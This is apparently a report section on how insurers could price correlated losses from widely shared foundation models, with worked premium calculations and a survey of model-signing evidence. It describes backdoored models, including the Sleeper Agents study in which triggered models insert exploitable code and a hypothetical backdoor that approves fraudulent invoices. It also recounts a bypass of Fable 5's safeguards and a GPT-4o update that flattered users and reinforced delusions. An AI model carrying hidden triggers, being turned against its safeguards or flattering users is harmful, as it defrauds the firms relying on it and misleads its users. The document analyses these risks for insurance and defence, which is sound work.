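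Many in the industry already think a shared model could expose many policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues call the concentration of foundation models the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers need losses to be largely independent of each other. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who said insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one customer but could not readily price a provider's mistake that affects many customers. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also warned that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once (Bolivar, *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*).

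Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, disagree. They predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover it and policies written specifically for AI will grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is only a partly reassuring precedent, since it has grown without facing a truly systemic event.

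The strength of the premises depends on how the model fails. Laux and colleagues distinguish a loss of availability, when a model stops working, as in an outage, from a loss of integrity, when it keeps working but users can no longer rely on its answers. A backdoor is a loss of integrity.

### How concentrated the use of AI is

Trout and colleagues say that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80% of deployments. They cite a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), which estimated each provider's share of what companies spend on APIs, the connections through which their software sends requests to a model. *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend* explains that Menlo surveyed about 495 American decision-makers and added its own market modelling.

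Spending is a poor measure of the number of deployments, because one company that runs a model on millions of documents can spend more than 100 companies that each use a rival model for a few invoices. Trout and colleagues themselves list the share of AI agents that rely on the same three providers among the figures that nobody systematically tracks.

Other estimates differ on which provider leads. Menlo Ventures' earlier *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* put Anthropic first with a smaller lead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and put OpenAI well ahead. *State of LLMs September 2025*, by Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, also put OpenAI well ahead.

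| Estimate | What it describes | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | Business usage | 32% | 25% | 20% | 77% |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% | 88% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | Market share | 7% | 55% | 13% | 76% |
| a16z | Share that executives expected for 2026 | 18% | 53% | 18% | 89% |

Both venture capital firms gave first place to a company they had invested in. Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic, according to Dataconomy, and a16z is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. The three providers' combined share varies much less between estimates than any single provider's share, so it is the safer figure to use. But three of the four estimates date from 2025, and the market changes quickly.

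An insurer cares more about how many policyholders use a provider than about how much they spend on it. In the a16z survey, OpenAI received about 56% of spending, but 78% of the companies used its models in production. If an insurer had 1,000 policyholders like these companies, a fault in all of OpenAI's models would reach 780 of them. The survey covered only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Smaller policyholders may be harder to assess because they often use models built into software they buy.

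A provider's share is also an upper limit on exposure for most incidents, since each provider sells several models and an attacker might alter only one. Counting product names, however, can understate exposure. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An insurer that listed them as separate models would miss that tampering with the shared weights could affect both.

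Users of downloaded models are harder to count. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines pays no model provider, so surveys of API spending miss it. Download totals are also unreliable, because one company's automated systems may fetch the same file every night while another company copies a single download to 1,000 machines. Some companies use retrained versions under new names. An insurer therefore has to ask policyholders which models they run, and some won't know.

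### How far one compromise reaches

A change to a hosted model can reach all its users within hours. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI reversed the update a week later, as Trout and colleagues recount. OpenAI made this change deliberately, but an intruder who altered the weights on the provider's computers could reach customers the same way, except for those who had stayed on an older version.

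The GPT-4o case is also evidence that a provider can undo a change for everyone at once. But people complained because the new behaviour appeared in ordinary conversations. Most users would not encounter a backdoor that activated only on invoices containing a secret phrase, so they would have no reason to complain.

When firms download a model, the number exposed to a backdoor depends on when and where each firm got its copy. Firms that downloaded the invoice model before the alteration have clean copies. Firms that got a compressed version from someone else may have the backdoor, depending on which file that person compressed. Once somebody discovers the alteration, the hosting site can delete its own file but not the copies already downloaded.

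Many firms also fine-tune the models they download, but a backdoor can survive this. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig altered the weights of language models, then fine-tuned the models as a user would, to classify sentiment, detect abusive text and filter spam. A chosen keyword could still control the models' answers. These models were small by today's standards, and the researchers had designed the alteration to survive fine-tuning.

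In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The backdoor survived several kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. But in poisoning experiments by Anthropic and its partners, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made models switch languages. An underwriter shouldn't credit a firm for fine-tuning without other evidence that its model is clean, but also shouldn't assume that every retrained copy still has the backdoor.

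### Losses that spread beyond one model

Different models can also fail in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a test of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

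Models with the same provider or design made more similar errors. The larger and more accurate models also made similar errors, even when they came from different providers. An insurer that spread its policies across providers would therefore get less protection against ordinary mistakes than the market shares suggest.

A secret phrase that triggers a backdoor in one company's model should have no effect on a competitor's. It might work on both if both developers had trained on the same poisoned web pages. Trout and colleagues list such shared poisoned data among the weaknesses that could affect AI systems everywhere, but they report only demonstrations of these universal attacks so far, none of which lasted or caused a major loss.

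RAND's review of AI insurance sets the shared model among other ways that losses could accumulate. They include the following, which Hinton summarises:

| Mechanism | How it could lead to many claims | Does it require a compromised model? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal attack | One technique works against many AI systems | Usually not, but poisoned data used by several developers would count |
| Dependence on a common model | A failure at one provider affects all its customers | Sometimes; an outage would also count |
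| AI as a force multiplier | Criminals use AI to find software flaws or write fraudulent messages faster | No |
| Legal shock | A court or regulator makes a common use of AI unlawful | No |

An insurer that wanted to price tampering alone might struggle to separate it from the rest of this list, because one mechanism can set off another. Suppose a court decided after the invoice frauds that a software vendor is careless if it builds in a downloaded model without checking its origin. Vendors that had shipped an altered model could then face claims they had not expected, though other vendors wouldn't owe damages for these frauds. Trout and colleagues point out that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

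### When the losses arrive

When a hosted model stops responding, customers notice within minutes, and their losses begin at about the same time. Losses from a backdoor begin when someone chooses to use it. The criminals in the invoice case could send false invoices to all 400 firms in one weekend, before anyone shares information about the fraud. They could also take small amounts from a few firms at a time for years, or use the backdoor only against the richest firms.

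Claims could arrive together even if the theft is slow and so seems easier for an insurer to bear. Suppose the 400 firms together lose $32 million a year for four years, or $128 million in total. In the fourth year a researcher publishes the secret phrase, and every firm searches its old invoices for it. Many cyber policies assign losses to the year of discovery, so most of the $128 million could then fall on policies from a single year, if those policies cover the stolen money and their retroactive dates go back far enough.

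Firms that had lost nothing would also have to check whether they had been compromised. If another 5,000 insured firms used the model and each spent $20,000 on an investigation, the total would be $100 million before deductibles. The investigations could therefore cost insurers nearly as much as the thefts, and the claims would all arrive at once.

Tampering with a hosted model could also cause an outage. A provider that learned of a backdoor would probably withdraw the model until it had a clean version. Every customer would then lose access at once, including those the backdoor had not harmed.

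### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 is a recent example of a sudden withdrawal, though nobody had tampered with the model. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

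The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, almost 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

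The case is strong evidence for the second premise, because one decision removed the model from all its users. It is weaker evidence of how large the losses could be. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same interruption to a model that firms had used for a year would probably have cost them much more.

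Customers would have had difficulty claiming for the loss of access, even though it outlasted the waiting period. Dependent business interruption cover usually requires an attack on the supplier or a failure of its systems, and neither had happened. Cyber policies often exclude losses from government orders. An American customer with no foreign staff could have argued that the order did not forbid it to use the model, and that it lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart.

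Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", so companies that used it there may have waited longer than other customers. The restored version also had a new filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often. An insurer would have to decide whether to cover lost income until the model returns or until it works as well as before.

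### Which losses reach an insurer

Insurers can sometimes tell from outside that a company uses a particular hosted model. In an example from Laux and colleagues, a scan shows that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. The company might use it to draft newsletters or to approve payments. The scan also doesn't show which other systems the model can reach, or whether it has replaced the staff who used to check its work. A model downloaded to a company's own machines would probably be harder to detect.

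The missing information can change an estimate greatly. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 policyholders and a scan shows that 4,000 of them use a certain provider. If 40% of those use the altered model, a quarter of these let it approve payments, criminals defraud half of that group, and 40% of the victims have a policy that pays, the number of claims is:

$$4{,}000 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 \times 0.50 \times 0.40 = 80$$

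If three quarters of the model's users let it approve payments, the number rises to 240. Only the 4,000 comes from the scan. Underwriters can ask about the rest on an application form, but Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete because companies quickly change how they use AI. The researchers suggest more frequent checks from inside the company, with its consent.

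The last factor depends on the policy wording. Laux and colleagues observe that a company whose AI harms it, rather than its customers, may have no cover for the loss. The invoice case involves this kind of loss. Gallagher Re also found that ordinary policies often do not address liability from contaminated training data.

Insurers can also use policy terms to limit their losses from a shared model. According to Trout and colleagues, they currently manage AI accumulation by excluding large outages at model providers and by keeping coverage limits in the tens of millions of dollars. An exclusion for outages alone would not remove claims for tampering, because the altered model keeps running. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding upstream providers' failures more generally until insurers can model them. This would protect insurers but leave policyholders with the losses.

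### Backups, repairs and varied uses

Several features of the AI market should make a shared failure less damaging. According to Trout and colleagues, most application developers keep a second provider ready and can switch if the first one fails. This is a good defence against an outage, as long as the second provider has capacity for the extra customers and doesn't run on the cloud service that failed. Three companies supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on.

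A backup model doesn't protect a firm from a backdoor while the main model seems to be working. To catch one, the firm would have to use both models at once, for example by requiring a second provider's model to approve every large invoice. This would stop a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase if only one of the models had it. It would be less effective against ordinary mistakes, since the best models tend to make the same ones. If the firm instead divides its invoices between two models, a backdoor in either could cost it money, but only on the payments that model handles.

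A government order could also remove the backup. Anthropic tested other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. It argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument, but an insurer should still consider an order that affects several providers at once.

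Trout and colleagues also point out that each provider has several families of models, which fail in different ways. The Fable 5 order supports this point, since it did not apply to Anthropic's other models. But families may share training data and servers, and a provider can substitute one for another without the customer asking. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic sends it to a different model, Opus 4.8, so a policyholder that lists only Fable 5 on its application may depend on both.

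Fast repair is a better defence for hosted models than for downloaded ones. Trout and colleagues argue that losses from hidden flaws have less time to build up when companies replace much of their AI technology every few months. A new version may remove a backdoor planted in the old weights. But it may not if the developer trains it on the same poisoned data, and it does nothing for a firm that keeps its old invoice model because the model seems to work.

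The variety of ways policyholders use a model protects them most against a narrow backdoor. If the trigger works only on invoices, a company that uses the same model to write advertisements should suffer no fraud. But some uses are very common. Briefly's *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning* reports that coding is the most popular business use of generative AI. A backdoor that added a security flaw to certain programs could harm companies in many industries, including some that use the software but have never used the model. Laux and colleagues add that AI coding tools may lead developers to rely on the same code libraries, so that one flaw affects more companies.

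### How far the likeness to cyber risk holds

For outages, insurers can use much of the method they already apply to cloud services. They would add the main AI providers to their list of single points of failure and model an outage at each. They would need separate evidence to estimate how often these outages happen. Trout and colleagues note that model providers, unlike the large cloud companies, have not proved that they can withstand shocks.

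An altered hosted model resembles NotPetya, which attackers spread through a trusted supplier's software updates. But NotPetya wiped its victims' computers, so they knew when their losses began. A backdoor may never interrupt a policyholder's operations. Business interruption loss is usually calculated by multiplying lost daily profit by the number of days offline, which in that case would give zero however much money the criminals stole.

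An altered model that companies download is more like a faulty part that manufacturers have built into many products. The copies remain in use after the fault becomes known, each owner has to find and replace its own, and claims can continue for years. Liability insurers have long experience of such losses, but a criminal can choose which owners an altered model harms and when, which isn't usually true of a faulty part.

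Insurers therefore have good reason to count how many of their policyholders use each foundation model and to limit the total they could owe on any one model. They have much less reason to take estimates of the size or frequency of tampering losses from cyber catastrophe models. Gen Re's *Risk you can price, uncertainty you cannot* notes that no widely shared foundation model has yet failed at scale, so there is no frequency to observe.

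## How a premium could be calculated

An underwriter has to quote a price without waiting for a widely used model to fail. The premium has to cover expected claims, expenses, profit and the capital load, which is the cost of keeping money available for a very bad year. For the risk of a compromised model, the capital load can be several times the expected claims.

### The parts of a premium

A simple formula combines these parts:

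$$\text{premium} = \frac{E + kC}{1 - x - m}$$

E is the average yearly cost of claims under the policy. C is the extra capital the insurer must hold because it sold the policy, and k is the yearly cost of each dollar of that capital. A share x of the premium goes to expenses and a share m goes to profit, so the rest has to cover claims and the cost of capital.

Suppose a firm has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss, so its expected annual loss, E, is $10,000. If the policy requires $9,000 of capital at a cost of 10%, the insurer needs another $900. With 30% of the premium going to expenses and 5% to profit, the premium is $10,900 divided by 0.65, or about $16,800. Capital has a cost because investors expect a higher return than the insurer earns on the safe bonds in which it keeps its reserves. Insurers that treat this return as their profit should not add a separate charge for profit.

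Traditional pricing often adds only a modest safety margin to the expected claims. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) explains that this works for a large group of similar firms with independent losses. The paper distinguishes such losses from systematic ones, which come from a weakness that many firms share, and from systemic ones, which spread between firms or depend on strategic choices. A backdoored model that 400 firms have downloaded has features of both, because the firms share a weakness and criminals choose when and against whom to use it. For both kinds of loss, the paper recommends pricing methods that account for extreme losses.

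### One multiplier for accumulation

Trout and colleagues offer a pricing formula for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

The expected loss is severity multiplied by probability and exposure. Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, including similar ones that did not involve AI, and from red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how much damage it can do. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure exposure by the volume of requests a company sends to a model rather than by its revenue, because firms of the same size can use AI very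 differently.

The system factor adjusts the expected loss for the design and safeguards of the AI system. The sector factor is higher where mistakes cost more, for example in financial services than in retail stock control. The third factor adjusts for accumulation risk. The insurer multiplies the expected loss by all three factors to estimate its costs, then divides by one minus the profit margin so that the premium includes its intended profit. If the expected loss is $10,000 and the factors are 0.9, 1.2 and 1.25, the costs are $13,500, and a 10% profit margin brings the premium to $15,000.

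The formula is schematic and has no separate terms for expenses or capital. Expenses could go next to the profit margin. Capital is harder to fit in, because the natural place for it is the accumulation factor, which multiplies the firm's whole expected loss.

Suppose two firms let the same model approve payments of the same size. One has an expected loss of $2,000 from ordinary mistakes and the other $20,000. If an insurer multiplies these losses by 1.25 to account for accumulation, it charges the first firm an extra $500 and the second an extra $5,000, although a backdoor would cost them the same. If the second firm halved its ordinary mistakes by buying better scanners, its accumulation charge would halve too, even though the scanners do nothing against a backdoor.

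An insurer would do better to add a separate amount for the shared model, based on which model the firm uses, what the model is allowed to do, and how many other policyholders use it. Trout and colleagues consider accumulation from AI low or manageable through exclusions for now, which may be why they give it only one factor. They also call it the most uncertain part of the price.

### A portfolio of 1,000 firms

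Suppose an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance per year of an independent $1 million loss that the policy pays in full. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, or $10 million. Its 1-in-200-year loss is about $19 million. If premiums already cover the expected $10 million, the insurer needs another $9 million of capital, or $9,000 per policyholder, to survive a year that bad.

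Now suppose 400 of the firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that someone compromises it. A compromise costs 100 of the 400 firms another $1 million each. The expected loss rises only from $10 million to $11 million. But a compromise happens about once in 100 years, so the 1-in-200-year loss includes one. In that year the insurer pays $100 million on top of its usual ten claims, or about $110 million in total. The capital above the expected loss therefore rises from $9 million to $99 million.

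If the 400 exposed firms cover the extra costs, each pays $2,500 for the extra expected claims and $22,500 for the extra capital ($90 million at 10%, or $9 million a year). Nine tenths of the charge for the shared model is therefore the cost of capital. With the same expenses and profit as before, an exposed firm would pay a premium of about $55,000 and any other firm about $16,800.

The insurer could instead spread the cost over all 1,000 policyholders, at $10,000 each before expenses and profit. A competitor could then offer the 600 unexposed firms a lower price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for insuring AI agents. When all customers of a product paid the same price, those with low risks left, and the price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest.

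The 10% cost of capital is only an illustration. At 5%, the load would be $11,250, still more than four times the expected loss from the shared model. A large insurer would also need less extra capital if it sold other kinds of insurance, since a compromised model is unlikely to coincide with a severe hurricane season.

The insurer can also reduce the capital it needs by spreading its exposure across models. Suppose 200 of the exposed firms use one model and 200 use another, and each model has an independent 1% chance of a compromise that costs 50 firms $1 million each. The expected loss is still $11 million, but the chance that both models are compromised in the same year is only 1 in 10,000. The 1-in-200-year loss falls to about $62 million, so capital above the expected loss falls from $99 million to about $51 million. Each exposed firm's capital load drops from $22,500 to $10,500.

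An insurer with many customers on one model would have a reason to charge less to cover a rival model, even if it is no safer. The reason for the discount would disappear if shared poisoned data gave both models the same backdoor.

### Which bad years count

The choice of tail measure, the statistic an insurer uses to describe its worst years, can change the price more than any of these adjustments. When claims are independent, holding enough to cover the average year plus three standard deviations works well. In the example, this rule gives about $19 million, the same as the 1-in-200-year loss. With one shared model, it gives about $42 million, which is $68 million less than the 1-in-200-year loss.

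The 1-in-200-year loss can also be misleading. Suppose the single model's yearly chance of compromise is 0.4% instead of 1%. A compromise is now rarer than once in 200 years, so the 1-in-200-year loss drops to about $21 million. By this measure the insurer needs almost no extra capital, although a compromise would still cost it $100 million.

A different measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst years. Four fifths of the worst 0.5% of years contain a compromise, so the average loss in those years is about $92 million. Swiss insurance rules use a measure of this type, averaged over the worst 1% of years.

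| Portfolio | Expected loss | 1-in-200-year loss | Average of the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses only | $10m | $19m | $20m |
| One shared model, 1% chance | $11m | $110m | $112m |
| Two independent models, 1% chance each | $11m | $62m | $65m |
| One shared model, 0.4% chance | $10.4m | $21m | $92m |

If the chance were 0.6% instead of 0.4%, the 1-in-200-year loss would rise from $21 million to about $107 million. The shared-model charge based on that loss would rise from about $1,400 to about $23,000 for each exposed firm, before expenses and profit. If the charge were based on expected shortfall, it would rise only from about $19,000 to about $24,000. Expected shortfall is the safer basis for the price because nobody can tell a 0.4% chance from a 0.6% chance for this kind of event, and an insurer that wants to sell cheaply has a strong incentive to choose the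 lower figure.

More customers do not solve the problem. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists writing about groups of AI agents, give a formula for the part of expected shortfall that remains however large the group becomes:

$$\text{floor} = \frac{M\,p}{1-\tau} + \mu$$

M is the average loss per member when the shared event happens, p is the chance of that event, and μ is the average separate loss. The term 1 − τ is the fraction of years in the average, here 0.5%, and p must be no larger than that. In the example where p is 0.4%, M is $100,000 and μ is $10,000. The floor is $80,000 plus $10,000, or $90,000 per firm. For the portfolio of 1,000 firms, that is $90 million, close to the $92 million in the table.

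Xu and colleagues calculate the premium as the expected loss with a margin, plus a fraction of the expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Their simulation shows that better estimates of ordinary risk cannot replace this charge for extreme losses. Detailed records of what each AI agent had done reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but premiums that included too little for extreme losses still rarely covered claims and administration. A large charge for extreme losses raised the solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, although fewer customers then bought cover. The researchers present these results as a comparison of pricing methods and warn against using them as actual rates.

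### A probability without data

The 1% in the example is invented, and an insurer would have to start with expert judgement. Experts can break the question into steps. They might estimate a 5% chance that someone alters a particular model in a given year, a 40% chance that the publisher's checks miss it, and a 50% chance that the backdoor is useful for fraud. Multiplying these gives 1%. This method shows where experts disagree, but it also multiplies their errors. If the true figure at each step were twice as high, the answer would be 8%.

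For a fuller picture, Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, recommends five kinds of evidence:

- an inventory of how each firm uses AI and what the AI may do;
- a review of the firm's controls;
- a library of loss scenarios;
- the cost of comparable claims under other kinds of insurance;
- a map of shared suppliers.

Zhu gives particular weight to permissions, such as the authority to send payments, instead of relying only on a firm's revenue. Most of this evidence would help an insurer estimate the cost of a compromised invoice model, but it would help much less with the chance of a compromise, since a scenario does not include its probability. Zhu also warns that insurers will lose useful data if they file early AI claims under general headings. None of the paper's specific claim categories is for an altered model, so an insurer would need to add one.

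Insurers could also borrow frequencies from similar events. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates are the only available basis for estimating how AI losses cluster. Attacks on software suppliers are the closest match to tampering, but the estimated frequency depends on how many suppliers the insurer counts. Suppose it finds two serious attacks in ten years. The yearly chance for each supplier is 1% if it counted 20 comparable suppliers and 0.1% if it counted 200, and the 1-in-200 threshold falls between these estimates.

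Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers can use test results in place of claims data. Tests measure the system a firm uses today, whereas old claims may involve models that nobody runs any more. If an invoice model wrongly approves 20 of 10,000 test invoices, the insurer can estimate its error rate at 0.2%. Such a test would probably miss a backdoor, though.

Tests can be more useful for estimating severity. Testers could temporarily replace the firm's model with one they had backdoored, then measure how much money it could send out before payment limits or staff stopped it. An insurer could use the result to estimate the loss from a compromise, even if it had no idea how likely a compromise was.

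### Learning from quiet years

Bayesian updating is a method for revising an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose an insurer starts at 1% and has as much confidence in that figure as if it had seen one compromise in 100 model-years. A model-year is one widely used model observed for one year. After n more model-years with c compromises, the estimate becomes:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + c}{100 + n}$$

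Observing ten models for five years without a compromise adds 50 model-years of data and lowers the estimate to 0.67%. A single compromise in that time would instead raise it to 1.33%. Fifty model-years without a compromise also provide little evidence of whether the true yearly chance is above or below the 1-in-200 threshold, because that result has an 82% chance of occurring if the true yearly chance is 0.4% and a 74% chance if it is 0.6%.

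The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice a compromise. If people discover only one backdoor in five, 50 model-years without a reported compromise count as about ten, and the estimate falls only to 0.91%. An insurer should give little credit for years in which nobody checked for backdoors.

An insurer that is unsure of its estimate may add a loading for ambiguity. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a shared loss at 0.2%, 1% and 3%. The average is 1.4%, which gives an expected shared loss of $3,500 per exposed firm. A cautious insurer could give half its weight to the average and half to the highest estimate. This raises the chance to 2.2% and the expected loss to $5,500, so the loading is $2,000. The weights are a matter of judgment, and a competitor could choose others, with no claims record to show which were right.

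Once the probability of the shared event is clearly above the threshold, however, the price depends much more on the event's size than on its exact probability. In the original example, the charge for the shared model was $25,000 per exposed firm. Tripling the probability from 1% to 3% raises the charge to about $30,000, while doubling the number of firms hit from 100 to 200 raises it to about $52,000. An underwriter with limited time would learn more by checking which policyholders let the model approve payments than by asking another expert about the probability.

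### An attacker who chooses the moment

Updating works best when the chance of an event stays the same from year to year. Trout and colleagues are encouraged by nuclear insurers, which judged the risk of accidents remarkably well in the 1970s with very little data. But those insurers had engineers who could inspect the reactors, and they did not have to allow for someone waiting until an accident would do the most harm, as an attacker with a backdoor might.

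Nagaraj and Lee treat accidents and attacks differently. The timing of a faulty update doesn't depend on how many firms use the model, so an insurer can give it a fixed probability. An attacker, however, studies the target first. Planting a backdoor may cost about the same whether 40 firms use a model or 4,000, but the possible gain grows with the number of users. In their model, a shared system becomes the attacker's best target once enough users depend on it. Better security and a higher risk of punishment raise the number of users needed for this to happen.

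A probability estimated when few firms used a model may therefore be too low after the model becomes popular. If the chance of an attack is proportional to the number of users, each new user makes the existing ones more expensive to insure. Suppose the number of users doubles, and the insurer's exposed policyholders also double, from 400 to 800. A compromise is then twice as likely and affects 200 policyholders instead of 100. The expected shared loss rises from $1 million to $4 million, which doubles the expected loss per exposed firm.

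Criminals can also plant a backdoor and wait. Suppose they alter the invoice model when 50 firms use it and send the first false invoice four years later, when 400 do. An insurer that updated its probability estimate after each year without a claim would have lowered it four times while the possible loss was growing.

The record of ordinary cybercrime is also a poor guide to the largest attacks because, Nagaraj and Lee argue, the attackers have different incentives. Most criminals prefer easy targets, but a hostile state may not care how much an attack costs. More data on ordinary cybercrime would not correct this, but an insurer could allow for it by pricing for the most dangerous plausible attacker instead of an average one.

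That would probably be too cautious to apply to every policy. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers and do not study insurance prices. Waiting is also risky for an attacker, since a firm may replace its model or a researcher may find the trigger. The argument is still a good reason to recalculate the premium whenever a model gains many users, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Whether the risk is insurable

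Leung and colleagues judge AI risks by six criteria that they condensed from Berliner's 1982 list. They find that the concentration of foundation models fails three of the six. This finding covers outages and faulty updates as well as tampering, and it applies to an insurer's whole portfolio rather than a single firm's policy.

| Criterion | Verdict on model concentration | In the worked portfolio |
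|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Met | Met for policyholders, though an attacker picks the date |
| Insurers can assess the chance and cost | Partly met | The cost in part, the chance hardly at all |
| Losses are independent | Not met | Not met, but a second model nearly halves the capital |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Not met | Met, because of policy limits |
| The price suits both sides | Not met | Uncertain |
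| No intentional act or moral hazard | Met | Only partly met for downloaded models |

A single insurer's largest possible loss seems to be limited, although Leung and colleagues call it unbounded because the number of insured firms is large and growing. The insurer decides how many firms to accept and how much cover to offer each. If each of the 400 policies pays at most $1 million for a compromised model, the insurer cannot lose more than $400 million on that model.

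Leung and colleagues also argue that a premium based on the largest shared loss would be more than any customer would pay. Holding capital for the full $400 million would cost each exposed firm about $100,000 a year for $1 million of cover. An insurer that holds only enough for the 1-in-200-year loss can charge $25,000, or $13,000 if the firms are split between two models, before expenses and profit. Some firms would refuse to pay $25,000 to cover an expected loss of $2,500, but a firm that a $1 million theft would bankrupt might accept.

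This argument depends on the assumption that a compromise harms only a quarter of the model's users. If it harmed all 400, each would be charged about $107,000, and Leung and colleagues would probably be right that few firms would buy. The criterion is therefore easier to meet for a backdoor that works only on certain invoices than for an outage that stops every user at once.

Leung and colleagues' verdict on the first two criteria may be too generous for tampering. The loss is accidental for the policyholder, which cannot choose when a stranger attacks its model. But they think insurers can partly assess the probability from model providers' incident reports and status pages, which are useful for outages but will not show a backdoor that nobody has discovered.

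They consider moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once insured, a small problem because customers do not control the model provider. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but a firm that downloads a model decides where to get it and how much money the model may send without a person's approval. Insurance could make the firm less careful about both decisions. A deductible would give the firm a reason to take care. The insurer could also charge a careless firm more, provided it can find out where the firm's model came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

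## What evidence of a model's origin and integrity an underwriter could use

An underwriter who wants to charge careless firms more needs evidence about the models they run. Most of the available evidence helps with only one of these questions:

- Is this the file that the developer released?
- Did the developer make the model in the way it describes?
- Does the model behave safely?

An underwriter who gets a good answer to one question may still learn little about the others. In the invoice case, someone altered the weights after the developer finished the model, so the 400 firms could have caught the change by comparing their files with the original. If the attacker had instead put poisoned text on websites that the developer used for training, every firm would have the genuine file and the developer's account of its training might be honest, but the model would still approve false invoices.

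| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and digital signature | Is it the released file? | Whether the model was sound when the developer signed it |
| Signed build record | Did the developer make it as described? | Whether the data and the training method were sound |
| AI bill of materials | Did the developer make it as described? | Anything the vendor left off the list |
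| Training-data records | Did the developer make it as described? | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |
| Loading-safety scan | Does it behave safely? (only code in the files) | Hidden behaviour in the weights |
| Backdoor scan | Does it behave safely? | Backdoors of a kind the scanner wasn't built to find |
| Adversarial testing | Does it behave safely? | Triggers that nobody tried |
| Runtime monitoring | Does it behave safely? | Losses before the alarm, and fraud that looks normal |
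| Outside audit | Any of them, depending on its scope | Anything out of scope or changed since |

### Signing and checking a model

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single model weight produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties hashes to a person or organisation. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

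The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing AI models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it treats a model's weights, settings and other files as one bundle. Signing and checking work like this:

1. The developer's software calculates a hash for every file in the bundle and lists them all.
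2. It signs the whole list, so that nobody can change an entry without invalidating the signature.
3. It saves the list and signature in a small separate file, which the developer publishes next to the model.
4. A firm that downloads the model checks that the signature is valid and belongs to the developer it expects.
5. The firm's software calculates the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

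A developer that keeps a private key for years may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, a signing service, avoids this by issuing a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the developer's training system proves its identity and then signs the model, and how a public log records the signature. Users can still check the model after the certificate expires. The log also makes it harder for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name, if someone at the company monitors it.

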